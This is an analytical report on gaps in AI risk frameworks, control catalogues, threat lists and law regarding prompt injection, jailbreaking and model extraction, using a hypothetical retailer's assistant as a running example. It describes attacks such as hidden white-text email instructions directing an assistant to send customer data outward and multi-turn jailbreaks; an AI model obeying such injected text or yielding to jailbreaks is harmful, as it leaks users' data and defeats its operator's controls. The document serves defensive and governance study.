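# Gaps in AI risk frameworks for prompt injection, jailbreaking and model extraction

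## What are these three attacks, and what do risk frameworks and control catalogues do?

Prompt injection, jailbreaking and model extraction are attacks on large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and on the software that companies build around them. In all three, the attacker sends text to the system, or leaves text where the system will read it, without breaking into it, and the model's response causes the harm. Organisations that run such software usually manage its risks with risk frameworks, catalogues of security controls, lists of known threats, and laws, all written by others. Many of these documents are older than the attacks or cover AI only in general terms.

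### One stream of text

A retailer might build a customer-service assistant for its website by renting a model from an AI developer and writing standing instructions for it, known as the system prompt. These tell the model to be polite, answer questions about orders and refund no more than a set sum. The assistant reads the support mailbox, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Each time a customer types a question, the software combines the retailer's instructions, the customer's words and anything it has fetched, such as an earlier email or an order record, and sends them to the model together.

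In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection research, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write this bundle as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (documents, web pages and results from other software). A model that works as intended follows s and u and treats d only as material. But the model does not receive three separate things, because software first turns all the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined that term in 2022, points out that any difference between instructions and user input is lost when both become a single list of integers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C likewise wrote that inside the model there is no data and no instruction,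 only the next token to predict.

Developers train their models to give some sources more weight than others. In the vendors' documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the developer's own rules outrank the system prompt, the system prompt outranks the user, and web pages and emails have no authority. Vendors differ on the details. The ranking is only a trained tendency, and suitable text can overcome it.

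### Three attacks on one assistant

A fraudster emails the retailer about a late parcel. Below the complaint, white text on a white background tells the assistant to send other customers' order details to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, the model reads the hidden lines along with the visible ones and may act on them. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. It is indirect prompt injection because the text arrived in content that the system reads. The attacker needs no account with the retailer and no direct access to the assistant, only control of something the assistant will read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),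 calls this capability resource control.

What the attacker gains depends on what the assistant can do. In Willison's harmless example, an injected line makes a translation app talk like a pirate. An attacker could gain much more from an assistant with access to a mailbox and a customer database and the power to pay refunds. The threat is real. Damianakis and Psounis list EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the victim clicking anything, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. That is only about one address in 100,000, but an agent (an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over several steps) may read a great many pages.

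A customer can also inject directly, by typing into the chat window a message that talks the assistant out of its refund limit.

Jailbreaking is prompting a model so that it produces what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a user might coax a chat assistant over a dozen messages into explaining how to make a poison. The attacker is the user, who needs only the ability to send messages and read the replies, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. The attacker gains the forbidden content itself.

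Meanwhile a rival firm opens a few dozen accounts and asks the assistant tens of thousands of ordinary questions about deliveries, faults and returns. It saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a common and often legitimate technique. Distillation without permission is a form of model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering some of its parameters (the numbers set during training), by querying it and studying its answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who used queries alone to recover one layer of commercial language models and the undisclosed width of their internal representations.

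The rival needs the same query access as the jailbreaker. It gains a product without paying for the development, and it may also gain help with further attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows how a model works internally can use stronger methods against it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a non-profit security foundation, adds that someone who has a copy, or even a similar model, can prepare attacks on it without anyone noticing.

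Weight theft has a similar result to model extraction by querying, but it works differently. An intruder breaks into the developer's storage and copies the files that hold the parameters, which gives them an exact copy of the model. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, querying can at best produce a different model that performs about as well. The two attacks also need different defences. OWASP classes extraction by querying as a threat that arrives through a model's inputs. It classes leaks of the model as conventional threats to a new kind of asset, so encryption, access restrictions and other ordinary security practices apply to them. The retailer in the example rents its model and so has no weight files to lose, but a rival can still harvest answers through its chat window.

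### Telling injection from jailbreaking

People confuse prompt injection and jailbreaking more than any other pair of these attacks, partly because both consist of persuading a model with words. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to defeat the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user with the attacker's text. Either can therefore occur without the other. An attacker who manipulates a support bot into recommending a competitor breaks only the owner's rules and doesn't have to defeat any safety training, so the attack is only an injection. A role-play trick used on a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because it overrides nobody's instructions. An attack can also be both, for instance when a retailer relies on its system prompt to keep its assistant off dangerous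 subjects and a user persuades the model to disobey it.

Injection and jailbreaking differ in whose instructions are overridden and who is harmed. Injection overrides the instructions of the retailer or the person using the assistant, who also bears the loss. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the victim of indirect injection is often the user, who may only have asked for a summary. A jailbreak gives the user the content they wanted, but harms the people that content is used to hurt and the reputations of the retailer and the developer. In March 2024, Willison thought the most common damage from jailbreaks was an embarrassing screenshot, but jailbreaks yield more as models become more capable.

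The difference matters to anyone buying protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe but miss an emailed request for the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The wording of the email is unobjectionable, and it is an attack only because of who sent it and what the assistant can do.

Published sources use these terms inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, but they also list jailbreaking as a technique of indirect injection, where the attacker is by definition someone else. Their index assigns an identifier to prompt injection but not to jailbreaking. They define model extraction as learning about a model's architecture or parameters. That definition fits the Carlini result better than it fits the rival who only wants good answers to copy. Damianakis and Psounis found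 that NIST's taxonomy and two widely used threat lists, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10, have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. A claim that a product or control "covers prompt injection" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose definition it uses.

### Four kinds of document

A risk framework describes how an organisation should identify, assess, treat and monitor its risks, usually without prescribing technical measures. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known example for AI. Such documents deliberately leave much open. Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy borrows its concepts of security and robustness from NIST's framework, decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept because they consider this too dependent on context.

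Control catalogues are more concrete than risk frameworks. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. A catalogue is a numbered list of controls to choose from, and NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the one that comes up most often in this field. An overlay is a selection of a catalogue's controls adapted for one kind of system.

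Threat lists, by contrast, catalogue attacks. Two examples are MITRE ATLAS, maintained by a US non-profit research organisation, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the newest edition of the Top 10 on 3 August, with cross-references to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and other lists. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023. The ranking reflects expert opinion as well as case counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners' view of the danger matches recorded incidents less closely for prompt injection than for leaks of sensitive information. The Top 10 suggests mitigations for each entry, but its purpose is to raise awareness. OWASP's overview warns that the list is deliberately incomplete and refers readers who want to audit an application to a separate verification standard.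 A cross-reference from a threat list to a control catalogue shows where the two overlap but does not add a safeguard to the catalogue.

Finally, binding law creates duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. NIST's guidance has no such force by itself, as Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote, though a statute, a contract or a government purchasing programme can make parts of it compulsory. OWASP's overview contrasts the EU's AI Act, which it describes as more concerned with outcomes, with ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which is built around controls. A company meets a control-based standard by showing that its controls exist and operate, whereas an outcome-based law requires it to show that it has reduced the risk far enough. OWASP notes that the AI Act also makes it mandatory to document the risk assessment, the choice of controls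 and the evidence that they work. Because the law does not specify which filters to install, the company's engineers go back to the standards and catalogues to find out what would count as enough.

### What a control looks like

SI-10, "Information Input Validation", is a typical entry in SP 800-53 and belongs to the System and Information Integrity (SI) family of controls. STIGViewer's *Information Input Validation* reproduces its one-sentence requirement, "Check the validity of the following information inputs", followed by a blank for the organisation to fill in. A discussion gives the example of a form field that should accept only numbers from 1 to 100, so "387" and "abc" are both invalid. In the copy kept by Open Security Architecture, the discussion also recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter, meaning any component that executes commands, so that the interpreter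 does not mistake content for a command.

The basic control has six optional enhancements. One, set out in SPARTA's *SI-10(1)*, lets only people authorised by the organisation override the validation manually, and requires an audit of these overrides.

An organisation adopts only part of the catalogue. NIST groups the controls into baselines, starting sets for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm. SI-10 is in the moderate and high baselines. The retailer might rate its assistant as moderate, because a leak of orders would hurt customers without endangering lives, so SI-10 would apply. The retailer then fills in the blank in SI-10, adds or removes controls where it can justify the change, gives each control an owner and records how the system meets it.

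Others may fill in the blank on its behalf. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires providers to validate all information inputs and document any exceptions, according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. West Texas A&M University's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* (2022) applies the control to every information resource on the campus network, makes their owners and custodians responsible for it, and gives October 2025 as the date of the last review. Its statement of purpose repeats NIST's discussion almost word for word. This is common practice, and it carries any vagueness in the catalogue into local policies.

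An assessor then checks the control. NIST's companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, offers three methods: examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test the system. The number field is easy to check. The assessor enters 387, sees whether the form rejects it, and records the control as satisfied or not. An authorised manager then decides whether the organisation can accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

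### What "under-specified" means

Suppose the retailer writes "web forms, the chat window and incoming email" in the blank. Its software enforces length limits, rejects disallowed characters and blocks malformed attachments. The assessor tries a few broken inputs, sees the system reject them and marks the control as satisfied. The fraudster's email would also pass these checks, because it is well-formed text of a reasonable length.

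SI-10 could be read more strictly, since a language model is arguably an interpreter and the control's discussion recommends screening what interpreters receive. But the entry contains no criterion for what makes an email valid input to a language model, so two competent assessors could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the retailer had met the requirement.

An attack is under-specified in a framework when the framework omits it, or names it without a definition, a control or a test. Prompt injection is under-specified in SI-10, even though the control's discussion mentions injection attacks by name. Jailbreaking and model extraction pose much the same difficulty for rules about access and valid input. A jailbreaker is a legitimate user entering text where text is expected, and each question a rival asks to extract a model is one that a real customer might ask.

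An organisation can therefore comply fully with a framework and still have no safeguard against an attack that specialists have known about for years. After a clean audit, management believes that someone has dealt with the subject, so nobody records the attack as a residual risk and nobody with authority decides to accept it. OWASP advises companies that cannot implement a control themselves to require it of their supplier and verify the evidence. This is sound advice for a retailer that rents its model, but the retailer has to know what to require. An under-specified framework gives it no requirement to copy into the contract, so the supplier doesn't have to address the attack either.

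There is a case for keeping these documents general, because a framework that prescribed particular filters would be out of date within months and would bind a hospital and a travel agency to the same measures. Omitting specific safeguards is easier to excuse in a risk framework, which is meant to structure an organisation's own judgement, than in a control catalogue, which is meant to list safeguards. Some organisations will also protect themselves without specific guidance. A retailer with a capable security team would anticipate an email with hidden instructions, and might bar the assistant from sending customer data anywhere while it reads outside mail. A less capable competitor would do nothing, yet an assessor who checked both companies against SI-10 alone could give them the same result.

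## What do the main frameworks say about these attacks, and what do they leave open?

SI-10 belongs to a catalogue written for all kinds of computer systems. Newer documents deal specifically with AI, and most name at least one of the three attacks. They give prompt injection the most attention, often fold jailbreaking into other categories, and list model extraction without defining it. None of the main documents sets a level of resistance that a system must reach, so a company can follow all of them and still not know whether its protection is good enough.

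### The documents and their editions

NIST publishes the two best-known American texts. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It lists outcomes to aim for under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its companion for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is also called AI 600-1 or the Generative AI Profile.

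The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Auditors can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 23894 (February 2023), also an international standard, gives guidance on AI risk adapted from the general risk standard ISO 31000, and companies cannot be certified against it.

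In Europe, Article 15 of the AI Act (June 2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and secure. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of large models show that they meet other parts of the Act. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification for AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Its successor, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a full European Standard, EN 304 223. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

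The threat lists are the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (3 August 2026 edition), MITRE ATLAS (continually updated), and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2e2025, March 2025).

In the table below, "defined" means that the document explains what the attack is. A control counts as specific if it targets that attack, and a test counts if the document calls for checking resistance to it. Red-teaming is a test in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws.

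| Document and edition | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023) | Not named | Not named | Named, not defined; no specific control or test |
| NIST, AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Named and defined; no specific control; red-teaming | Named and defined; content filters; regular evaluation | Named, not defined; no specific control; red-teaming |
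| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) and 23894 (February 2023) | Not named; general risk process | Not named; general risk process | No specific control or test; general risk process |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (June 2024) | Not named; general duty to resist manipulation | Not named; general duty, which fits less well | Not named; falls under "confidentiality attacks"; no set test |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | No measure of its own | Named, not defined; safety measures must withstand it; model evaluations | Protects stored parameters; no measure specific to copying by query |
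| ETSI, EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Indirect form named, not defined; limits on permissions; general security test | Not named; general security test | Described as reverse engineering; rate limits; evaluation of outputs |
| OWASP, Top 10 (August 2026) | Named and defined; mitigations; test method in a separate guide | No entry of its own | Inside "Unbounded Consumption"; rate and resource limits; test method in a separate guide |
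| MITRE ATLAS (updated continually) | AML.T0051: named and defined; mitigations; no set test | AML.T0054: named and defined; mitigations; no set test | AML.T0024: named and defined; mitigations; no set test |
| Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2e2025 (March 2025) | Named and defined; mitigations; no set test | Named and defined, but without an index identifier; mitigations; no set test | Named and defined; mitigations; no set test |

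### What NIST's framework concedes

AI RMF 1.0 covers security in about half a page. NIST lists the common concerns as adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them), poisoned training data, and the loss of models, data or other intellectual property "through AI system endpoints" (addresses where software accepts queries). The last concern describes model extraction, but the term appears only in Appendix B, which compares AI with conventional software. The appendix says that guidance published before the framework cannot "comprehensively address security concerns related to evasion, model extraction" and other attacks on machine learning. It lists the risks of generative AI and the complex attack surface of AI systems (all the places where an attacker can get at them) as further gaps in that guidance.

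NIST's concession is about earlier documents, but the framework does little to make up for their shortcomings. For security, it refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Risk Management Framework, which are older and covered by the same criticism. NIST still considers them useful, and they are, since a company with weak passwords and no logs can't protect a language model. But by NIST's own account, they don't fully address model extraction.

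Under Measure 2.7, the framework's main security outcome, the organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function". The evaluation therefore covers an attack only if somebody listed it in the earlier mapping step. If a retailer's mapping left out emails with hidden instructions, its evaluation could omit them too and still meet Measure 2.7.

The NIST framework does not mention prompt injection or jailbreaking by name. This is understandable, because NIST published it only months after Willison coined the term "prompt injection". The 2024 profile is therefore a fairer test of how NIST treats these attacks.

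### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The profile identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes actions to manage them, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Prompt injection comes under the ninth risk, information security. NIST defines it as changing the input to a generative AI system so that the system behaves in unintended ways. In the indirect form, the attacker plants prompts in data that the system is likely to retrieve, and NIST notes that researchers have already used this to steal proprietary data and run malicious code. The fraudster's email to the retailer fits NIST's definition.

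Jailbreaking comes under a different risk, the one for dangerous, violent or hateful content, where a single sentence explains it as manipulating prompts to get around output controls. Model extraction has no definition. The information security section mentions that merely querying a closed model can reveal undisclosed facts about it, but omits the other half of the attack, which is copying the model's behaviour by collecting its answers.

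The most relevant action, MS-2.7-007, is to red-team the system for resilience to a list of attacks. The list puts prompt injection among attacks on generative AI and model extraction among attacks on machine learning. A separate action on privacy is also to red-team for model extraction, as well as for leaks of training data. For jailbreaking, MS-2.6-007 recommends regularly evaluating how users might circumvent safety measures.

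These are substantive tests that go well beyond the framework. A retailer that followed them would try hidden instructions on its assistant before a fraudster did. But the red-teaming action doesn't specify how many attempts the team should make, whether the attackers should know the defences, how to score a partial success, or what result should stop a release. Either an afternoon with twenty old prompts from the internet or a month's work by specialists would satisfy its wording.

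Elsewhere in the profile, in action GV-1.3-002, NIST tells organisations to set their own minimum thresholds and apply them when deciding whether to deploy. NIST tags this action with weapons information, confabulation (confident but false output) and dangerous content, but not information security. A reader who works through the profile by risk category will therefore find advice on thresholds for the harms that jailbreaking causes, but none for prompt injection.

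The profile is also stronger on testing than on prevention. For harmful output, it suggests content filters and written criteria for which requests an application should refuse. The closest it comes to a control for prompt injection is input filtering, which NIST suggests for harmful content and for AI obtained from other companies. These measures might not catch a politely worded request to forward some order records.

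The profile's coverage of prompt injection is thin partly because of how NIST wrote it. Its public working group concentrated on four subjects: governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. The profile's actions mostly follow those subjects. Measures for tracing AI-generated images and text recur throughout, while the red-teaming action mentions prompt injection as an example in brackets. NIST describes the profile as open to further risks and actions in later revisions, so the thin coverage reflects the group's choice of subjects at least as much as a considered view that prompt injection needs no further coverage.

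### The international standards and EU law

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company identifies its own AI risks, chooses how to treat them, and compares its choices with an annex of 38 reference controls, explaining any it leaves out. The annex covers areas such as testing, monitoring and event logs, but has no control dedicated to any of the three attacks. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a working process for finding and treating risks. If the retailer's risk assessment omitted prompt injection, a knowledgeable auditor could criticise the assessment but could not cite a missing control. ISO/IEC 23894 can help the company carry out a better assessment, but it is guidance, so the auditor cannot enforce it.

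Article 15 of the AI Act is binding, so its wording matters more. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned components, inputs designed to make the model err, "confidentiality attacks" and model flaws. Indirect prompt injection fits the general duty well, since the fraudster is an unauthorised third party who changes what the assistant does. Model extraction can be read as a confidentiality attack. Jailbreaking fits less well because the attacker is usually an authorised user, although a lawyer could argue that a jailbreak prompt is an input designed to make the model err.

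Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security, and it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about parcels would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to the retailer.

The code of practice covers a different group, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of the adversarial pressure that safety measures must withstand. Few other governance documents attach a duty to jailbreaking by name. However, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains them to the regulator. The security commitments focus on preventing theft of a model's parameters, and deal much less directly with a rival who copies a model by collecting its answers through an ordinary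 account.

### ETSI's requirements

ETSI's standard is the closest in form to a control catalogue. ETSI's announcement of the preceding specification described 13 core principles with 72 trackable principles beneath them, and gave indirect prompt injection as one of the challenges that set AI apart from traditional software. The introduction to the 2025 standard repeats the point about indirect prompt injection, but neither the list of definitions nor any provision mentions the attack. The provision on threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how) recommends covering data poisoning, along with model inversion and membership inference, two attacks that reveal facts about the training data. The recommendation does not include prompt injection, jailbreaking or model extraction.

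The frameworks still contain useful requirements, though they take careful reading to find. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Both hidden instructions in an email and jailbreak prompts meet that definition. Under the ETSI standard, developers and system operators "shall" design their systems to withstand such attacks. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so anyone who claims to conform to the standard must follow this provision.

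It is hard to see how anyone could check ETSI's requirement that AI systems "withstand" attacks. No system could pass if the word means that no attack ever succeeds, and ETSI gives no measure for any weaker meaning. The standard advises developers and operators to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after they have applied controls.

The provision on permissions is far easier to audit. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its makers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs and assess the risk of each. An assessor could ask the retailer why the assistant can read every customer's orders when it is answering only one customer. The requirement applies even if nobody involved knows about prompt injection, and it limits what a successful attack can do. Some danger remains, because an assistant that handles refunds needs permission to make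 them.

For model extraction, ETSI requires developers who offer an API (an interface through which other software can query the model) to apply controls against attacks made through it. One example is limiting the rate of access, which slows reverse engineering. ETSI also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct its non-public aspects. These provisions are more specific than anything in the two NIST documents. But the standard doesn't specify a rate, and a limit on each account would do little against the rival in the earlier example, who spread ordinary questions over a few dozen accounts.

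Jailbreaking has the weakest coverage. The closest provision recommends evaluating outputs to make sure they don't give users "unintended influence over the system". That would cover some jailbreaks and some direct injections, but only an assessor who already knew about these attacks would read it that way.

ETSI follows the same pattern on testing as NIST's profile. Developers must test what they release as part of a security assessment, operators must test before deployment, and both should use independent testers with relevant skills. ETSI sets no threshold, and operators choose their controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk.

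One requirement does address risks that nobody records. When developers identify a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the system operators, who must tell the users. A retailer that rents its model would therefore have a written warning about prompt injection. The requirement applies only once the developer has identified the threat, but by the end of 2026 no serious developer could plausibly claim not to have identified prompt injection.

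### How the threat lists divide the attacks

Threat lists name the attacks more readily, but they define them differently. The OWASP Top 10 defines prompt injection very broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, it covers any input, from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. A customer could therefore commit a prompt injection by accident. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells red-teaming software, adds that the 2026 entry covers instructions hidden in images and audio as well as text.

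Jailbreaking has no entry of its own on OWASP's list. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, which describes the 2025 edition, presents jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. This is defensible as a description of technique, but it causes problems for testing. A supplier can run a library of jailbreak prompts and report that it tested for prompt injection, the first item on the list, without ever trying an email with hidden instructions.

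Model extraction has moved more than the other two attacks. The first edition of OWASP's list, in 2023, gave it its own entry, LLM10 Model Theft. The next edition folded it into Unbounded Consumption, a category for excessive use of a model, also numbered LLM10. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists two versions of the attack: copying a model through its API, and using its answers as synthetic training data for another model. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* shows that the category rose to sixth place in the 2026 edition and that improper output handling came last, which makes it the new LLM10. A contract that requires "protection against LLM10" without giving a year now refers to improper output handling instead of model extraction. Respan warns of this problem for anyone who mapped controls, tests or questionnaires to the older numbers.

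Classifying extraction under consumption also affects which safeguards people consider. According to Respan, the category is defined by an attacker triggering expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, and the usual remedies are limits on input size, request rates and spending. These limits suit attacks that run up a bill. But a rival who pays for every query and stays within a normal customer's volume costs the retailer nothing extra, and the retailer's loss is the value of the answers as training data.

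The cross-references in the 2025 entry also blur the distinction between model extraction and weight theft. *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, a Japanese translation, reproduces links to the ATLAS techniques for exfiltration through a model's interface (AML.T0024), which includes model extraction, and exfiltration by conventional cyber means (AML.T0025), which is the route to weight theft. They are listed alongside links on denial of service and running up costs. A reader who assumes the linked techniques are equivalent would conclude that one set of controls works for all of them.

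MITRE's ATLAS gives prompt injection and jailbreaking separate identifiers, AML.T0051 and AML.T0054, and places model extraction under AML.T0024, together with two attacks that recover information about training data. The descriptions of prompt injection and jailbreaking still overlap, because MITRE has described a jailbreak as the product of a carefully crafted prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues leave a similar overlap.

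ATLAS is the most practical of the three vocabularies for a company to use for these attacks. It gives each attack a stable number that a contract or test report can cite, and it numbers weight theft separately from extraction by querying. OWASP's list is easier to read and explains more about what to do. The NIST taxonomy is the most useful for understanding how attackers' access and goals differ. A crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in established frameworks, which helps a security team translate between vocabularies.

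### How much protection is enough?

The frameworks divide only partly into general governance documents and lists of specific threats. AI 600-1, a governance document, defines two of the attacks and calls for tests of all three. ETSI prescribes a recognisable safeguard against extraction, and the threat lists include mitigations. The documents are most alike in that none states how well a safeguard has to work.

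Suppose the retailer sends its assistant 1,000 test emails with hidden instructions and 20 succeed, an attack success rate of 2%. The retailer has now done the red-teaming NIST suggests and the security testing ETSI requires, and has dealt with the first item on OWASP's list, but it can't tell from any of these documents whether to launch. If 50 hostile emails arrive in a month and real attackers do no better than the testers, it should expect about one success a month. That might be tolerable if the worst result is a rude reply, but not if each success exposes the customer database. Real attackers may also do much better than the testers, since they can keep adjusting their emails until something works.

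NIST deliberately sets no figure for tolerable risk. AI RMF 1.0 leaves risk tolerance to context, as Vassilev and colleagues later did, and tells organisations to set a reasonable tolerance where no established guidance exists. It also gives a scientific reason, the lack of agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk. Eighteen months later, in the profile, NIST still called the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature and warned that laboratory tests may not carry over to real conditions. Given these measurement problems, any single figure set in 2023 or 2024 would have been close to arbitrary.

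These reasons justify leaving out a universal pass mark, but they are weaker grounds for leaving out the test conditions. An assessor can learn little from the retailer's 2% without knowing how many attempts were made, how skilled the attackers were, what they knew about the defences, and what counted as success. An organisation can report all of these without agreement on what the result should be.

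OWASP's ranking cannot fill the gap, because it orders risks by importance and does not measure protection. The 2026 ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents. Respan reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. By incident count alone, prompt injection would drop out of the top ten. The project's leaders attribute this to teams defending against the attack well enough to keep clear-cut cases out of public databases.

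That may be right, but the count would look the same if the attack were rare, or if victims recorded the resulting leak without tracing it to an injected instruction. These explanations can't be told apart from the figures, so a company can infer little about its own exposure from the attack's first place on the list.

OWASP's advice has moved away from expecting to block every attack. In the September announcement of the new edition (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said that security has to assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and that it needs enforceable limits on what a system can access, decide and do. This agrees with ETSI's provision on permissions. It also means that a company has to measure how much damage a fooled model can do, rather than how often the model is fooled.

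### The case for general wording

The governance documents use general language deliberately. NIST wanted a framework that any sector could use under any legal regime, and that would catalogue outcomes without imposing "one-size-fits-all requirements". Because the framework is voluntary, organisations also have to be willing to adopt it, and a long list of compulsory filters would drive many of them away.

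General text also lasts longer. Measure 2.7 of the framework calls for an evaluation of security and resilience. NIST wrote it before most companies had considered prompt injection, and it needed no amendment when they did. The 2024 profile attached the new attack to the existing outcome. Over roughly the same period, OWASP's more detailed list went through three editions, and one of its numbers referred to a different category in each. ETSI's standard contains both general text that will last and details that have dated. Its provision on permissions will make sense for years, but its bibliography was out of date on publication because it cited the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy nine months after the 2025 edition came out.

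The argument holds only if companion documents supply the missing detail and people read them. NIST planned a formal review of the framework no later than 2028, but promised to consider comments on the accompanying Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, twice a year. ETSI leaves examples to a guide, TR 104 128, and conformity assessment to a separate specification, TS 104 216.

Relying on companion documents is a weakness because they are seldom binding. ETSI lists both of its companions, along with the OWASP and MITRE material, among references that are "not required for conformance", so a company can meet the standard without reading them. NIST's framework leaves generative AI to the profile, and the profile leaves thresholds to the organisation. An organisation without specialists has nobody to hand that decision to. NIST also left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future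 work, so when the framework was published there was no evidence that organisations using it were better protected.

A standard meant to last has good reason not to name a particular filter, but it could still define prompt injection. The basic idea has hardly changed since 2022, so a one-sentence definition would not have become outdated. A framework could also require testing without naming a technology, by having each organisation record which of the three attacks it tested, how many attempts it made, what the attackers knew, how often they succeeded and who accepted the remaining risk. Each organisation would still set its own limits, and an assessor could then tell the careful retailer from the careless one.

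## How are gaps found, and what have published gap analyses shown?

Researchers look for gaps in three main ways: they compare frameworks clause by clause, score a framework for weaknesses in its text, or map each known attack to existing controls and see what risk remains. The studies broadly agree that the frameworks identify risks better than they explain how to treat them. Their percentages and coverage tables deserve more caution, because they depend heavily on categories the researchers chose, and several of the researchers were offering a framework of their own.

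### Comparing frameworks clause by clause

A clause-by-clause comparison starts with a list of goals that a framework should serve. Researchers write a rule for what counts as covering a goal, search each document for passages that satisfy the rule, and record a rating with the passages it is based on, so that anyone who disagrees can check them.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, applied this method to services in which a provider runs a model and customers reach it over the internet, as the retailer does. They defined six security goals and rated how well seven groups of documents cover them. The documents include OWASP's Top 10, ATLAS, NIST's framework and profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. They counted a goal as covered if a document lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the document addresses it only through general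 governance or a neighbouring category.

Two of the goals matter most for the three attacks. Model extraction violates the confidentiality of the model and the application around it. Prompt injection and jailbreaking violate "behavioural integrity", which requires the model to follow its provider's policy and the order of priority between the developer's instructions and the user's. OWASP's 2025 list covers both goals, and ATLAS has techniques that correspond to both. NIST's documents cover model confidentiality only partly. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses both goals only at the level of the management system. The AI Act covers both only partly, because the relevant articles bind only high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models.

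These ratings are too coarse to show whether a document covers a particular attack. A document can get the top rating for behavioural integrity by covering prompt injection, even if it omits jailbreaking. OWASP's rating for model confidentiality comes from its entries on sensitive information and leaked system prompts. Zhou and colleagues count its entry on copying a model through an API under a different goal, availability and cost. They rated OWASP's 2025 edition, although the 2026 edition had been out for three months when they last consulted the list.

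The gap Zhou and colleagues stress most concerns "service integrity", which means that customers get the model they contracted for and pay only for what they use. No framework in the review requires that customers be able to check either. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the advertised model. Such substitution also matters for prompt injection, because a retailer's tests of one model would reveal little about a cheaper one that a reseller had secretly substituted. But Zhou and colleagues added service integrity to their list because existing taxonomies lacked it, so they were likely to find it missing from the frameworks too.

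Coverage in this sense means that a document lists a threat, which may still have no working defence. The review looked at defences separately, by coding 120 research papers. Of the 20 defences meant to protect behavioural integrity, only 5 had been tested against a full adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Another 7 had been tested against a partial one and 8 against none. Researchers had tried 64% of the attacks and measurements on a commercial service, but only 30% of the defences.

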